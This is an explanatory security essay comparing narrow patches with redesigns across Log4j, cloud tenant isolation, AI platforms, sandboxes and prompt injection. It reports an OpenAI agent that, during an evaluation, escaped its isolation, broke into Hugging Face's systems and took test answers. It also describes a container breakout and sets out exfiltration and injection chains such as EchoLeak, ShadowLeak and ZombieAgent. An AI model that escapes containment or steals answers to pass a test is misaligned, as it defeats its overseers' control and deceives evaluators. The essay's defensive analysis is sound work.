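The fix in Log4j 2.15.0 turned off lookups in log messages, but it was incomplete. Programs can also attach values to their log entries, such as a user's login name, and some configurations still inserted these values through lookups. Apache's first notice of this flaw, CVE-2021-45046, preserved by The Mail Archive, rated it 3.7 out of 10 because it could make a program stop responding. Apache now rates it 9.0 because it could let attackers run code.

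Version 2.16.0 is the design change in this sequence. The Register's *Apache takes off, nukes insecure feature at the heart of Log4j* (2021) describes it as removing the handling of lookups in messages entirely. The next two flaws were in features it left in place. A lookup in the logging settings could still refer to itself, and the component that writes logs to a database could still use JNDI. The last flaw was much harder to exploit because the attacker needed permission to edit the settings. Apache now treats people with that permission as trusted.

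Operators who could not upgrade Log4j had a similar choice between changing a setting and deleting part of the library. TechTarget's *Log4j gets a second update as security woes pile up* reports that Apache first suggested a setting that turned off lookups in messages, but later found that it left some attacks possible. According to the advisory that Marinho quoted for the SANS Technology Institute, programs that formatted messages in certain ways could still reach the lookup code. Apache then recommended upgrading or deleting the JNDI lookup component from the library file. Deleting the component worked whichever route an attacker used.

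None of the seven Log4j flaws that Apache lists for 2025 and 2026 lets logged text trigger a lookup or run code. Apache's rules still count such an attack as a vulnerability, and a paid programme for finding flaws in Log4j has been running, so a lack of interest is unlikely to explain the absence. The absence is good evidence that the removal worked, although the intense scrutiny in December 2021 may also have led developers to fix other flaws in that part of the code.

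The same developers still have trouble with rules that they enforce route by route. When Log4j sends logs over an encrypted connection, it should check that it has reached the right server. Its developers fixed a flaw in that check in 2020 and another in version 2.25.3. The second fix worked when an administrator turned the check on through one setting, but Log4j still ignored another setting for the same purpose. That flaw is now CVE-2026-34477, though Apache's page still describes 2.25.3 as fully addressing the earlier flaw. A fix for faulty log formatting also missed some code, which led to CVE-2026-49844. Two of the seven recent flaws were left over from incomplete fixes, and none of the seven belonged to the class the developers had removed.

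Version 2.15.0 was useful because it closed the route in the default configuration while attackers were scanning the internet for it. Few projects would delete a feature on the first day. But each new version meant more work for everyone who used the library. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response, and the Board reported that repeated discoveries caused confusion and "patching fatigue". The Board also expects vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or more.

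The Board gives 2.17.1 as the fix for CVE-2021-44832, but Apache's page gives 2.17.0, so relying on one list is risky. The later version is the safe choice.

### Why broken access control has stayed common

Broken access control, which covers missing or faulty checks on what a user may do, has not had a comparable decline. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that ranks the most serious risks to web applications, puts it first. On average, 3.73% of the applications tested had at least one of the 40 kinds of weakness in the category. According to Invicti, it was also first in the previous ranking, while injection, which includes XSS, fell two places to fifth. These rankings are consistent with structural fixes working better for injection, but they do not prove it, because they show only relative positions and the access-control category now also includes server-side request forgery.

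No website owner wants a stranger's text to run as code, so a browser maker can enforce that rule for every site. The rules for who may read a document depend on the product. Access may be limited to the owner or extended to colleagues, a support worker or anyone with a link, and the list can change while the program is running. A compiler can't tell from code that fetches document 512 whether the person asking owns it. The Dify code that lacked ownership checks compiled and ran as its developers had written it.

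A compiler can still ensure that a check happens. A team could copy Google's method by creating an "authorised document" type that only the checking function can produce, and making every function that displays documents accept nothing else. Code that skipped the check would then fail to compile. But the compiler could not tell whether the check was correct, so it would accept a checking function that compared only the tenant, as in Dify's attachment flaw.

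Row-level security moves the access check into the database. An administrator writes a condition for a table, such as "the owner column must match the current user", and the database applies it to every query. If a developer adds a search page and forgets to check ownership, the query still returns only the current user's rows. This is the nearest equivalent in access control to a safe-by-default framework, because the rule also covers routes added later.

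Row-level security, in which the database checks each row against access rules, protects data only if it is set up correctly. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, someone has to switch it on for each table. While it is off, any account with general access to the table can read every row. Once it is on, a table without any rules returns no rows to ordinary users, which is a safe failure. The table's owner and the database's administrators normally bypass the rules, so a platform that connects with such an account gets no protection. The application also has to tell the database correctly which user is making the request.

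Lovable is a service that builds web applications from a written description. The applications it generated commonly let the user's browser connect directly to the database with a key that every visitor receives. Where no server code checks these requests, row-level security is the only barrier. The public record for CVE-2025-48757 covers Lovable up to 15 April 2025 and attributes the flaw to insufficient row-level security, which let people without an account read or change tables belonging to generated sites. Lovable disputes the record, saying that customers are responsible for protecting their own applications' data.

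Lovable's argument resembles AWS's position on Strands but is weaker, because many customers chose Lovable to avoid having to write code or understand databases. A single enforcement point was available, but it protected only the tables where someone had switched it on and written a sensible condition. Google's frameworks turn their protections on for every application, without product teams needing to know they exist. A service like Lovable could do something similar by refusing to publish an application until every table has the protection on, though it would still have to judge whether each condition is strict enough.

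### Model files that can run code

AI platforms have a problem similar to Log4j's, in which a program follows instructions contained in what is supposed to be data. Python programs often save data in a format called pickle, and many AI models have been distributed that way. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and the program that opens the file follows them. These instructions can include calling a function, which is how a malicious adapter could run code in LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift.

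PyTorch's restricted loading mode, which LLaMA-Factory had left off, keeps the file format but limits the instructions in a file to a list of approved operations, enough to rebuild the numbers in a model. This is stronger than a blocklist, but the loader still interprets instructions that an attacker may have written, and it protects users only if every way of opening a file goes through it.

CVE-2025-32434 allowed a malicious file to run code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, even with the restricted loading mode on. The flaw was in an older loading routine that PyTorch kept for files in a previous format, and version 2.6 stops the restricted mode from using that routine. A project that had fixed a flaw like LLaMA-Factory's by turning on the restricted mode was therefore still exposed if it ran PyTorch 2.5.1 or earlier.

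Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, takes the other approach. Each file has a short header that lists the name, type, size and position of every block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The format cannot express a function call, so the loader has no calls to approve or reject. An attacker could still exploit a programming mistake in the loader, as in any program that reads untrusted files, but would have to find one and could not simply write an instruction into the file.

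There are no counts of pickle flaws before and after safetensors comparable to Android's, so the argument for safetensors rests on how the format works. Safetensors should eliminate most of the unsafe model loading that Dong and colleagues found in five AI projects. It does not cover a model that comes with its own Python program, which some models need because their structure is unusual. Users who agree to run that program trust its author as much as they would with a pickle file. A platform that accepts both formats also remains exposed to pickle attacks, because an attacker can still upload a pickle file.

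## Separating customers in the cloud

A platform that opens model files written by strangers should expect some of those files to run code. On a shared service, the machine that opens one customer's file may also handle other customers' data, so the provider needs boundaries between customers that hold even when one customer's code is hostile. A flaw that lets someone run code is a small problem that a patch can fix if those boundaries hold, but otherwise it can expose every customer.

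### How providers keep tenants apart

The simplest design uses one program to serve every customer and check who owns each record. A single missing check exposes another customer's data, as in Dify's cross-tenant flaws. A provider can instead run each customer's work as a separate process. The operating system normally stops one process from reading another's memory, but code with administrator rights on the machine can override this.

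A container is a group of processes with its own view of the machine's files, network and programs, so it looks like a separate computer to the code inside. But all the containers on a machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and hardware, so a kernel flaw can let code out of one container and into the rest. iximiuz Labs, a training site for container technology, reports that AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a container this way in 2026, through a flaw in the Linux kernel.

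A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on a hypervisor, software that imitates a computer's hardware. An intruder who takes over that kernel still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, which offers much less to attack than a kernel does. Virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly than containers, so providers often put several containers in each one. If those containers belong to different tenants, the protection between the tenants is only as strong as a container.

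Network rules and credentials determine how far an intruder can go after getting in. Code that never escapes its container can still do great damage if the container holds a password to a database of every customer's records.

### SynLapse: three patches and a redesign

Azure Synapse is a Microsoft service for combining and analysing data. Customers give it the passwords to their databases, and a machine called an integration runtime uses them to connect to the databases and process the data. Customers can run that machine themselves, choose a dedicated container in Microsoft's cloud, or use the default, which is a pool of machines shared by many customers.

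*SynLapse* (Pahima, 2022) describes how one Synapse customer could break into another's account. Tzah Pahima, a researcher at Orca Security, found that a third-party driver for Amazon's Redshift database put text from a customer's connection settings into an operating-system command. On a customer's own machine, this only let them control a machine they already controlled. Synapse's interface did not offer this type of connection on the pool of machines that customers shared, but the server accepted a request for one.

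On the shared pool, the attacker's code had the highest privileges on the Windows machine. The process it ran in held several companies' credentials. The machine also stored a certificate for an internal management server, and anyone with the certificate and the name of a customer's workspace could take on that workspace's identity and run code on its runtimes. Pahima considered access to this certificate the main flaw, more serious than the ability to run code on a shared machine.

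Microsoft first tried to block the connections that led to the driver. The dates below are Orca's.

| Date in 2022 | What Microsoft changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | Blocked the generic database connector on shared runtimes | Similar connectors under other names led to the same code |
| 10 April | Blocked those connectors and revoked the certificate | One more connector of the same family |
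| 15 April | Blocked all but the connectors that build their own settings, and fixed the flaw in the driver | One permitted connector let customers override its settings, but the original attack no longer worked on the shared pool |
| End of May | Gave the shared runtimes short-lived machines and tokens with few permissions | Orca reported no bypass |

Microsoft's *Vulnerability mitigated in the third-party data connector used in Azure Synapse pipelines* (2022) dates the first fix to 2 March and calls the two bypasses additional attack paths to the same vulnerability. The first two patches were incomplete for a simple reason: Microsoft blocked a list of connectors, and Orca found one missing from the list.

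On 4 January, Orca had sent Microsoft the keys and certificates it had extracted, but Microsoft did not revoke the certificate for 96 days. Orca also recommended running jobs on short-lived virtual machines and limiting what the certificate allowed. Either change would have reduced the harm from a flaw in any connector, including undiscovered ones.

Microsoft and Orca disagreed publicly about whether the April fixes were enough. In its advisory of 9 May, reproduced in exploitDog's *ADV220001* (2022), Microsoft said the fixes "fully address this vulnerability" but also promised stronger isolation between tenants. According to TechTarget, Orca wrote the same day that the "underlying architectural weakness is still present". Orca Security (2022) warned that the separation was too weak to protect one tenant's secrets from another. Both companies could have been right, since Microsoft was describing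 the reported flaw, while Orca was concerned about what the next person to run code on a shared machine could reach.

Orca dropped its warning in June, after Microsoft told it that both recommendations were in place. Pahima does not describe an attack on the new design, so Orca was making an informed judgement based on Microsoft's description. On 1 June, Orca also reported a flaw in Spark, another part of the service. Microsoft's *Vulnerability Fixed in Azure Synapse Spark* (2022) traces the flaw to a script that ran with elevated privileges when customers connected shared folders. The new isolation was for integration runtimes, so the Spark flaw is weak evidence of whether that isolation worked.

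SynLapse is still the clearest evidence in this section for redesign. One researcher bypassed two narrow patches within weeks, then accepted the new separation between customers as sufficient.

### ChaosDB and the PEACH framework

Wiz had found a similar problem in August 2021 in Cosmos DB, Microsoft's hosted database service, and named it ChaosDB. Cosmos DB included notebooks, pages where customers write and run code next to their data. A customer's code could gain administrator rights inside its container and remove the network restrictions, because Microsoft had set them inside the container too. Wiz then reached internal services and obtained the keys to other customers' databases.

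Microsoft closed the route by turning off the notebook feature within 48 hours of the report. But it could not replace customers' main database keys for them and had to ask customers to do it. As with LiteLLM, closing the route did not cancel keys that someone might already have copied.

In December 2022 Wiz published PEACH, a framework for reviewing how well a cloud service separates its tenants. The letters stand for privilege, encryption, authentication, connectivity and hygiene. A reviewer checks whether each tenant's environment has only the permissions it needs, whether each tenant's data has its own encryption key, and whether a credential from one environment works only for that tenant. The reviewer also checks whether environments can contact each other, and whether the provider has left secrets, logs or tools in them that could help an attacker.

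SynLapse involved weaknesses in privilege, authentication and hygiene, and ChaosDB involved a weakness in at least connectivity. Under PEACH, the protection a service needs also depends on how much customers can make it do, so a form that accepts a date needs less than a notebook that runs any program. Many AI services are closer to the notebook, because running a customer's model can mean running the customer's code.

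### AI clouds in 2024

Wiz tested the separation between customers on three AI services by signing up as a customer and running hostile code. At Hugging Face, Wiz uploaded a malicious pickle file to the service that runs customers' models. The code in the file could have gained wider privileges and reached other customers' models. A second weakness, in the system that builds customers' applications, could have let an attacker tamper with software that other people used.

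The first attack depended partly on how Hugging Face had set up Kubernetes, software that runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine in Amazon's cloud can collect its own credentials from an internal service called the metadata service. Wiz's container could reach that service too, and so could act as the machine. CyberMaterial's *AI Service Risks Unveiled* summarises the advice that followed, including a setting that stops containers from reaching the metadata service.

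TechRadar's *Hugging Face says it fixed some worrying security issues* reports that Hugging Face and Wiz mitigated the problems together. Hugging Face announced that it had adopted Wiz's products for finding known vulnerabilities and cloud configuration mistakes. Such scanning can find gaps in an existing boundary, but someone still has to build the boundary and extend it to each new service.

Replicate runs AI models that customers package as containers. Wiz found that the container running its model shared a network with another container, which had an unencrypted connection to a queue of requests from many customers. A hostile model could therefore have read or altered other customers' requests and results. Replicate encrypted its internal traffic and restricted what model containers could do on the network. These are design changes because they also protect against hostile models that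 reach the same connection another way.

SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models, had internal services that did not require a login. A training job could get past the network restrictions, collect customers' cloud credentials and take control of the cluster. According to Wiz's timeline, SAP fixed the first flaw on 16 February 2024, and Wiz got around the fix 12 days later using two other flaws. By 15 May, SAP had fixed everything Wiz reported. The timeline does not show whether SAP also made its internal services require a login in general, which would protect better against the next flaw.

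### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Two years later, an attacker got much further into Hugging Face than Wiz had reported doing. According to OpenAI, its own models broke into Hugging Face's systems after getting around the controls that isolated them from the internet during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the agent was trying to cheat by stealing the answers to its test.

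Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and a fuller report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The agent entered through the workers that process uploaded datasets. A dataset's settings can tell the worker where to find the data. Hugging Face checked web addresses in those settings against an approved list but did not check paths to files on the worker itself (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 2026). The agent could therefore read the worker's secrets, access tokens and source code without running any code there.

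The second route did run code. The worker treated some text in the settings as a template and carried out instructions in it, which is broadly the mistake Log4j made with logged text. (The disclosure of 16 July had described the first route differently, as a loader that ran code supplied with the dataset.)

Patches could close both routes, but most of what happened next involved no flaw that a patch could fix. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) points out that the agent requested some of its access tokens in the normal, documented way, and the cluster issued them for 24 hours because its configuration allowed it. These were the main boundaries that were missing or too weak:

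| Boundary | What the agent could do without it |
|---|---|
| Keeping workers away from the metadata service | Collect the machine's credentials and act as the machine |
| Narrow permissions for a storage driver, and a rule against privileged containers | Start a container with full access to the machine underneath |
| Separate administrators for each cluster | Control several internal clusters with one stolen credential |
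| Secrets stored apart from ordinary workloads | Read 136 keys at once, including one for the company's private network |

The single credential belonged to a shared connector that had full administrator rights because of an old configuration error. The figure of 136 keys comes from Tailscale, whose software Hugging Face used for its private network. Tailscale found no flaw in its own product. The agent had a valid key, and Tailscale asked why a reusable, long-lived key existed.

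Despite that access, the only customer content the agent opened was five datasets that seem to contain test problems and answers. It also read an internal database and obtained permission to change source code, though according to noze a review found no unauthorised changes. The agent's narrow goal probably explains the small loss better than Hugging Face's isolation does, since an attacker who controlled several clusters and wanted customers' private models might well have got them. This account comes from Hugging Face itself, and noze noted that no independent forensic report had confirmed it.

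Hugging Face closed the two routes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened its admission controls, the rules that decide which containers a cluster will start. According to noze, it blocked all containers in the cluster from reaching the metadata service. The last two measures are design changes because they apply to every container, including those in future services. The company also mentioned "additional guardrails" without explaining them. It did not say in its disclosure whether each dataset now gets its own virtual machine, which would separate one uploader's code from everything else.

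### Did the 2024 changes cover the 2026 entry point?

The changes made after Wiz's report apparently did not cover the dataset workers. Wiz had entered through the service that runs models and the agent through the one that reads datasets, but both then collected a machine's credentials from the metadata service. Advice to block that step had been public since 2024, but Hugging Face blocked it for all the containers in the cluster only after the intrusion.

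It is less clear why the dataset workers were exposed. Hugging Face may have protected the model service and overlooked these workers, or its protection may have covered them and failed. Scanning for known vulnerabilities would not have found the two flaws, which were new and in the company's own data processing. A configuration scan could in principle have flagged the reachable metadata service and the connector with full administrator rights, but it is not clear from the public accounts whether one did.

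If Hugging Face did limit the 2024 repair to one service, the 2026 attack exploited a variant of the same flaw, because the same boundary was missing in another of the company's products. The 2026 attacker was also more persistent than most. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of its actions over four and a half days. Docker's *17,600 Actions* argues that a skilled person could have combined the same weaknesses, and that the difference was how many paths the agent tried and how quickly it replaced one that failed. Blocking a single path delays such an attacker less than it delayed earlier ones.

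Tailscale suggests two ways to remove long-lived keys from machines that run untrusted work. A secret store can hand out only temporary credentials, or a separate server can add the credential to each request so that the machine never holds it. Tailscale sells the second kind of product, and its claim that this would have kept the agent from reading the 136 keys is plausible but untested. An attacker who controls a machine could still send requests through such a server, so the server would also need to limit what each machine may request.

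### NVIDIA's container software

AI clouds have an extra weak point because their containers need to use graphics processors. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which sets up that access, runs with high privileges on the host machine whenever someone starts a container, and it processes images that customers may have written. Three serious flaws in the toolkit let a malicious image get past the container's boundary.

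| Flaw | Disclosed | What was missing | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | A guarantee that a file path would not change between the check and its use, which could expose the host's files | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | The same guarantee, which the first fix had not fully restored | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | A rule that settings from the image must not affect a privileged program on the host | 1.17.8 |

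The second flaw resulted from an incomplete fix. The third had a different cause, but the toolkit again let a customer's image influence privileged software outside the container. A provider that upgraded promptly each time would have closed each published route, but throughout the period it would still have relied on containers that a hostile image could escape.

Wiz, which reported the first and third flaws, advised providers not to treat containers as a strong security barrier and to add at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine. If each customer had a separate virtual machine, an attacker who used any of the three flaws would have reached only a machine holding the attacker's own work. The drawback, especially for small jobs, is that dividing a graphics processor among virtual machines is harder than sharing it among containers.

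Virtual machines would not have been enough in the other cases. In SynLapse, the certificate gave broad access and would have been just as useful to an attacker inside a virtual machine. Hugging Face's dataset worker exposed its secrets before anyone had escaped isolation. Providers need to limit both the code and the credentials inside each environment, and limiting the credentials is often easier.

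### What customers can check

A cloud provider can repair its service for everyone at once. Customers using Synapse's shared pool got the April 2022 fixes automatically, while those who ran their own machines without automatic updates had to install them. Hosted services therefore avoid much of the backlog of known, unpatched flaws in software people run themselves.

But customers cannot examine the repair or the design behind it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Security Advisory Insufficient Tenant Separation in Azure Synapse Service* reproduces Orca's explanation of why it withheld technical details in May 2022. Orca feared that the details would help attackers find more vulnerabilities, and wanted to give organisations time to reconsider using the service. Worried customers could do little more than stop using it or move to a dedicated runtime.

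The public record also consists mostly of services where someone broke through the isolation between tenants, since researchers rarely report failed attempts. It is therefore hard to tell how often tenant isolation works, or whether companies that redesigned after an incident did better than those that only patched. PEACH gives customers specific questions to ask a provider, such as whether other tenants' jobs run on the same kernel and what a credential stolen from one job could give access to. Customers would still have to rely on the provider's own answers.

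## Sandboxes and restricted modes that were bypassed

In 2025 AWS told customers of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its managed service for running agents, that they could run code in a sandbox mode that offered "complete isolation with no external access". Two security teams found that code in this mode could still send data out. Cases like this show that a design change isn't necessarily final, because a boundary can still leave a way through.

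### Amazon's sandbox and the address lookup

AgentCore's Code Interpreter runs code written by a developer or an agent's model, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Each session runs in its own small virtual machine, and the customer chooses how much of the network it can reach. Sandbox mode was supposed to allow access only to S3, Amazon's file storage service.

But code in that mode could also make DNS lookups, which turn a name such as example.com into a numerical address. A lookup goes to a server run by whoever owns the name, so a program can hide data in the names it looks up and receive instructions in the replies. BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, used this channel to control a sandboxed session and copy files out of S3.

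The attack needs hostile code inside the sandbox, which prompt injection or a compromised software package could supply. The damage depends on the session's credentials. The default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every S3 bucket in the customer's account and every secret in its password store. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, pointed out that customers often attach powerful roles to these sessions because they trust the word "sandbox". A misleading label can therefore leave customers worse off than a boundary they know is weak.

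BeyondTrust reported the channel on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix two months later, then withdrew it because of unspecified "other factors". On 23 December it told BeyondTrust that it would rewrite the documentation instead. It said the service was operating as expected, because sessions have to look up S3's address to use S3. It directed customers who wanted full isolation to VPC mode, in which they configure the network themselves. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026. AWS closed the channel on 15 April, so using S3 apparently never required sessions to look up every name on the internet.

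VPC mode did not solve the problem by itself either. Mariusz Gebala, a cloud consultant who has written an auditing tool, examined both modes in April and found that AWS had tightened sandbox mode, but VPC mode still let lookups out unless the customer added a DNS firewall. AWS had also mentioned that firewall to Unit 42 as a way to stop this kind of leak. A customer who followed the advice to switch to VPC mode but did not add the firewall would still have been exposed.

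Unit 42 found a second weakness in the part of AgentCore that runs the agents themselves. Its metadata service, which supplies a machine's credentials, answered requests without requiring a session token. An attacker who could make an agent fetch a chosen address might have obtained the agent's credentials. From 14 February 2026 AWS required a token for newly deployed agents, but its browser and code tools continued to accept requests with or without one.

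None of these findings involved breaking the virtual machine, which BeyondTrust praised. AWS had isolated the code well but left open a service that the code needed. OpenAI made a similar mistake. Researchers at the security company Check Point found a hidden outbound channel in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that this channel was also DNS.

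### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting for people who handle sensitive material. OpenAI offered it to organisations in February and to personal accounts in June. The setting is designed on the assumption that prompt injection will sometimes succeed, and it is meant to block the last step of an attack, in which private data leaves the conversation. When it is on, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages and loses agent mode, Deep Research and the ability to download files.

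OpenAI said that the mode disables these tools "deterministically", meaning that a fixed rule turns them off rather than a model deciding case by case. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, considered this crucial because an attacker can subvert a model's judgement but not such a rule. He also noted that the setting's existence implies that ChatGPT's defaults do not robustly protect against a determined data thief.

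OpenAI overlooked a channel in ChatGPT's feature for previewing web pages. ChatGPT can display a page it has written inside the conversation, in frames that the browser restricts. OpenAI had altered the page's function for opening new windows so that it could intercept attempts to open them. But the frame's browser settings still permitted pop-up windows and let them escape the frame's restrictions. Check Point found that a page could obtain an unaltered copy of the function.

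The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that a window opened this way was outside the sandbox and could send chat messages to an attacker. Victims first had to do something such as open a malicious shared chat or use a malicious custom version of ChatGPT. In the older desktop application, the attack then required no clicks.

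OpenAI removed the two browser permissions on 18 September 2026, and the details became public on 5 November. Check Point tested the change and confirmed that its technique no longer worked. This was a good repair because the browser now blocks the window however the page tries to open it, whereas the interception depended on controlling every copy of a function inside a page the attacker had written.

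A week before Check Point's disclosure, the security company Parameter Labs described another serious flaw in the same preview feature, which could let an attacker take over someone's account with a shared ChatGPT link and one click on the preview. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two were different vulnerabilities in one component. Removing the pop-up permissions closed Check Point's route, but the preview still ran strangers' code next to private conversations.

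OpenAI never promised complete protection. Its help page, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that data could still leave through connected applications, "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" or new techniques. The preview flaw fits that warning, because Lockdown Mode restricts a list of features that can reach the outside, and the list omitted previews. The mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

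### Filters in Semantic Kernel and n8n

AgentCore and Lockdown Mode limited where data could go. Other products let outsiders supply small pieces of code and tried to recognise the dangerous ones. Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, did this in a search feature. If a user asked for hotels in Paris, the feature put the word "Paris" into a line of Python and ran it to find matching records. The model supplied that word, so someone who controlled what the model read could make it supply code instead.

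The developers had anticipated malicious code. According to Microsoft (2026), a checker rejected anything except a single small function, searched it for a list of dangerous names, and ran it without Python's built-in functions. Microsoft's researchers bypassed these protections because the list omitted several names they needed, and their code reached the operating system by moving from one ordinary Python object to another, without using the built-in functions. They also noticed that the checker ignored one of Python's ways of referring to part of an object, but they did not need that gap.

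The fix for this flaw, CVE-2026-26030, switched from mainly blocking harmful expressions to allowing only approved ones. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package accepts only listed functions and listed kinds of expression, such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values. The record under test is the only thing code can refer to by name. A short blocklist remains as an extra layer. The developers now have to decide which harmless expressions a search needs instead of foreseeing every harmful one, and a search for hotels needs very few.

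n8n, a workflow builder, had a harder problem because its users write expressions for all sorts of purposes. An expression is a snippet of JavaScript that fills in a setting when a workflow runs, for example by converting an email address to lower case. n8n ran these snippets on its server after a filter had checked and rewritten them. Pillar Security, which studied the filter, called it quite sophisticated. It parsed each expression, blocked dangerous functions, and kept a denylist of properties that code could use to reach the rest of the server.

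In December 2025 n8n fixed CVE-2025-68613, which let people with permission to edit workflows run commands on the server. Rapid7 (2025) lists three fixed versions and describes the change as "additional safeguards to restrict expression evaluation". In February 2026 n8n disclosed CVE-2026-25049, a way past those safeguards. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company credited as many as ten researchers with finding it. Fatih Çelik, who had reported the first flaw, said the two could count as one vulnerability because the second was just a bypass of the first fix.

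The cause was a mistaken assumption that a property name would always be text. n8n is written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that checks the types of values when developers build the program. That check enforced the assumption in n8n's own code, but not in expressions, which arrive while the program is running. An expression could therefore supply another kind of value, which the filter did not examine.

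More escapes followed. The software company JFrog described one, CVE-2026-1470, in JFrog's *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape*. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27577* (2026) records another from 25 February, and NVD's *CVE-2026-65591* records a further bypass, which became public in July. Two in September attacked the machinery around the filter:

- In one, an expression could replace the checking function itself, so that forbidden names passed unchecked (SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-86076*).
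- In the other, an expression could replace a standard JavaScript function that n8n later used when it assembled code to run (SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-86083*).

That makes seven flaws in one mechanism in about ten months. The patches for the two September flaws were narrow. n8n made its checking function impossible to overwrite and kept a private copy of the standard function. Both changes were sensible, but neither would protect other functions that an expression might tamper with.

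By then n8n had also changed the design. Its *Expression engine* explains that, from version 2.35.0, the server by default runs expressions in a separate instance of the JavaScript engine, with time and memory limits. An expression that replaces a function there should change only its own copy. SecureLayer7, a security testing company, reports that CVE-2026-86083 does not affect the new engine. However, the patch altered a file whose name suggests that it belongs to that engine. SecureLayer7 also calls switching engines an incomplete remedy and still advises upgrading.

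n8n has not finished the change. Users' browsers also evaluate expressions, to preview results while someone edits a workflow, and the editor still uses the old engine by default. CVE-2026-86076 could run code in the browser session of anyone who opened a malicious workflow. n8n strongly recommends an isolated engine for the editor too, but administrators have to turn it on.

### Where the limit sits

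A filter inside a language has to determine from a program's text whether it could ever do something forbidden. This is very hard in Python and JavaScript, because a program can assemble names while it runs, reach one object through another, and redefine functions. The filter may also share memory with the code it checks, which is how n8n's expressions could replace the checking function. A limit outside the language applies to the operation itself, so the operating system or hypervisor can refuse a network connection regardless of how the code is written.

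Outside limits are not automatically safe, as a second Semantic Kernel flaw shows. One of the framework's plugins runs Python in an isolated cloud sandbox, and a helper function on the user's own machine copies files out of it. The developers had accidentally labelled that helper as a tool the model could use, and it did not check where it saved files. A malicious prompt could make the model write a harmful file in the sandbox and use the helper to copy it to the user's machine, where it would run at the next sign-in. Microsoft removed the helper from the model's tools and added a check on file locations.

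| Boundary | Where the limit sat | What went wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore sandbox mode | In the network | Lookups allowed for any name | Documentation changed, then channel closed |
| ChatGPT page preview | Partly in the page's JavaScript, partly in the browser | Interception avoided; browser settings too loose | Browser permissions removed |
| Semantic Kernel search | In Python | Dangerous names missing from a list | Allowlist |
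| Semantic Kernel code sandbox | In a separate cloud environment | A tool outside the sandbox was open to the model | Tool withdrawn; file locations checked |
| n8n expressions | In JavaScript | Seven escapes | Separate engine by default on the server |

The cases mostly support the general rule. Attackers got past the language filters by writing the same forbidden action in a different way, so each patch left other ways to try. The limits enforced outside the language failed because developers had allowed a channel or tool they should have blocked, and blocking it closed that route to every program. No attacker in these cases broke the virtual machine or the browser's own restrictions.

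Five boundaries are too few to show how often each kind fails, and most of the escapes were from n8n. The repairs at AWS and OpenAI are also less than a year old. Kernel flaws can break containers, as they did at OpenAI, so a limit imposed from outside also needs patches. n8n's new engine is a middle case, because an isolated instance of a JavaScript engine can share a process with the server and relies on the engine having no serious flaws.

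### Prompt injection, one guardrail at a time

Each of those boundaries had a defect that its developers could find and remove. Prompt injection is different because a language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text. Developers can train the model to prioritize the user's instructions, but nothing in it enforces that distinction the way a database separates commands from values. A patch can block a particular trick or a route for leaking data, but the model remains vulnerable to prompt injection.

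Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a user's email and documents, had several guardrails when researchers at the company Aim Security found EchoLeak in 2025. An attacker only had to send an email. If the user later asked Copilot a question that led it to read the email, hidden instructions could make Copilot send out private data without a click. The attack, CVE-2025-32711, got past these defenses in turn:

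| Guardrail | Why it did not stop EchoLeak |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for prompt injection | The email read like instructions to a human recipient |
| Removal of outside links from Copilot's answers | The code did not recognise every way of writing a link |
| A browser rule limiting where images may load from | An approved Microsoft service would pass the request on |

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers did not have to do anything. Later in 2025, the researcher Adam Logue got data out of Copilot another way, using a diagram with a link disguised as a login button. Unlike EchoLeak, this attack required the user to click. Microsoft responded by removing working links from such diagrams. Logue's attack did not need the gaps EchoLeak had used, because any feature that displays a link or loads a picture can be used to send data out.

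ChatGPT had a similar sequence. The Hacker News' *ShadowLeak Zero-Click Flaw Leaks Gmail Data via OpenAI ChatGPT Deep Research Agent* (2025) describes an email with hidden instructions that made the agent collect personal details from the inbox and send them to an attacker. The data left directly from OpenAI's servers, where the victim's employer could not see it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025.

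Radware, the security company that had found ShadowLeak, then revived the attack "with modest effort", according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*. The new version, ZombieAgent, followed the letter of OpenAI's new rules and still extracted the data. It also planted entries in ChatGPT's long-term memory so that the attack would persist. Radware concluded that attackers can easily write prompts that "technically comply" with such rules.

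### Vassilev's proof

In May 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, the US standards agency, published a proof that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt exists that will make the AI system disregard them. The paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931.

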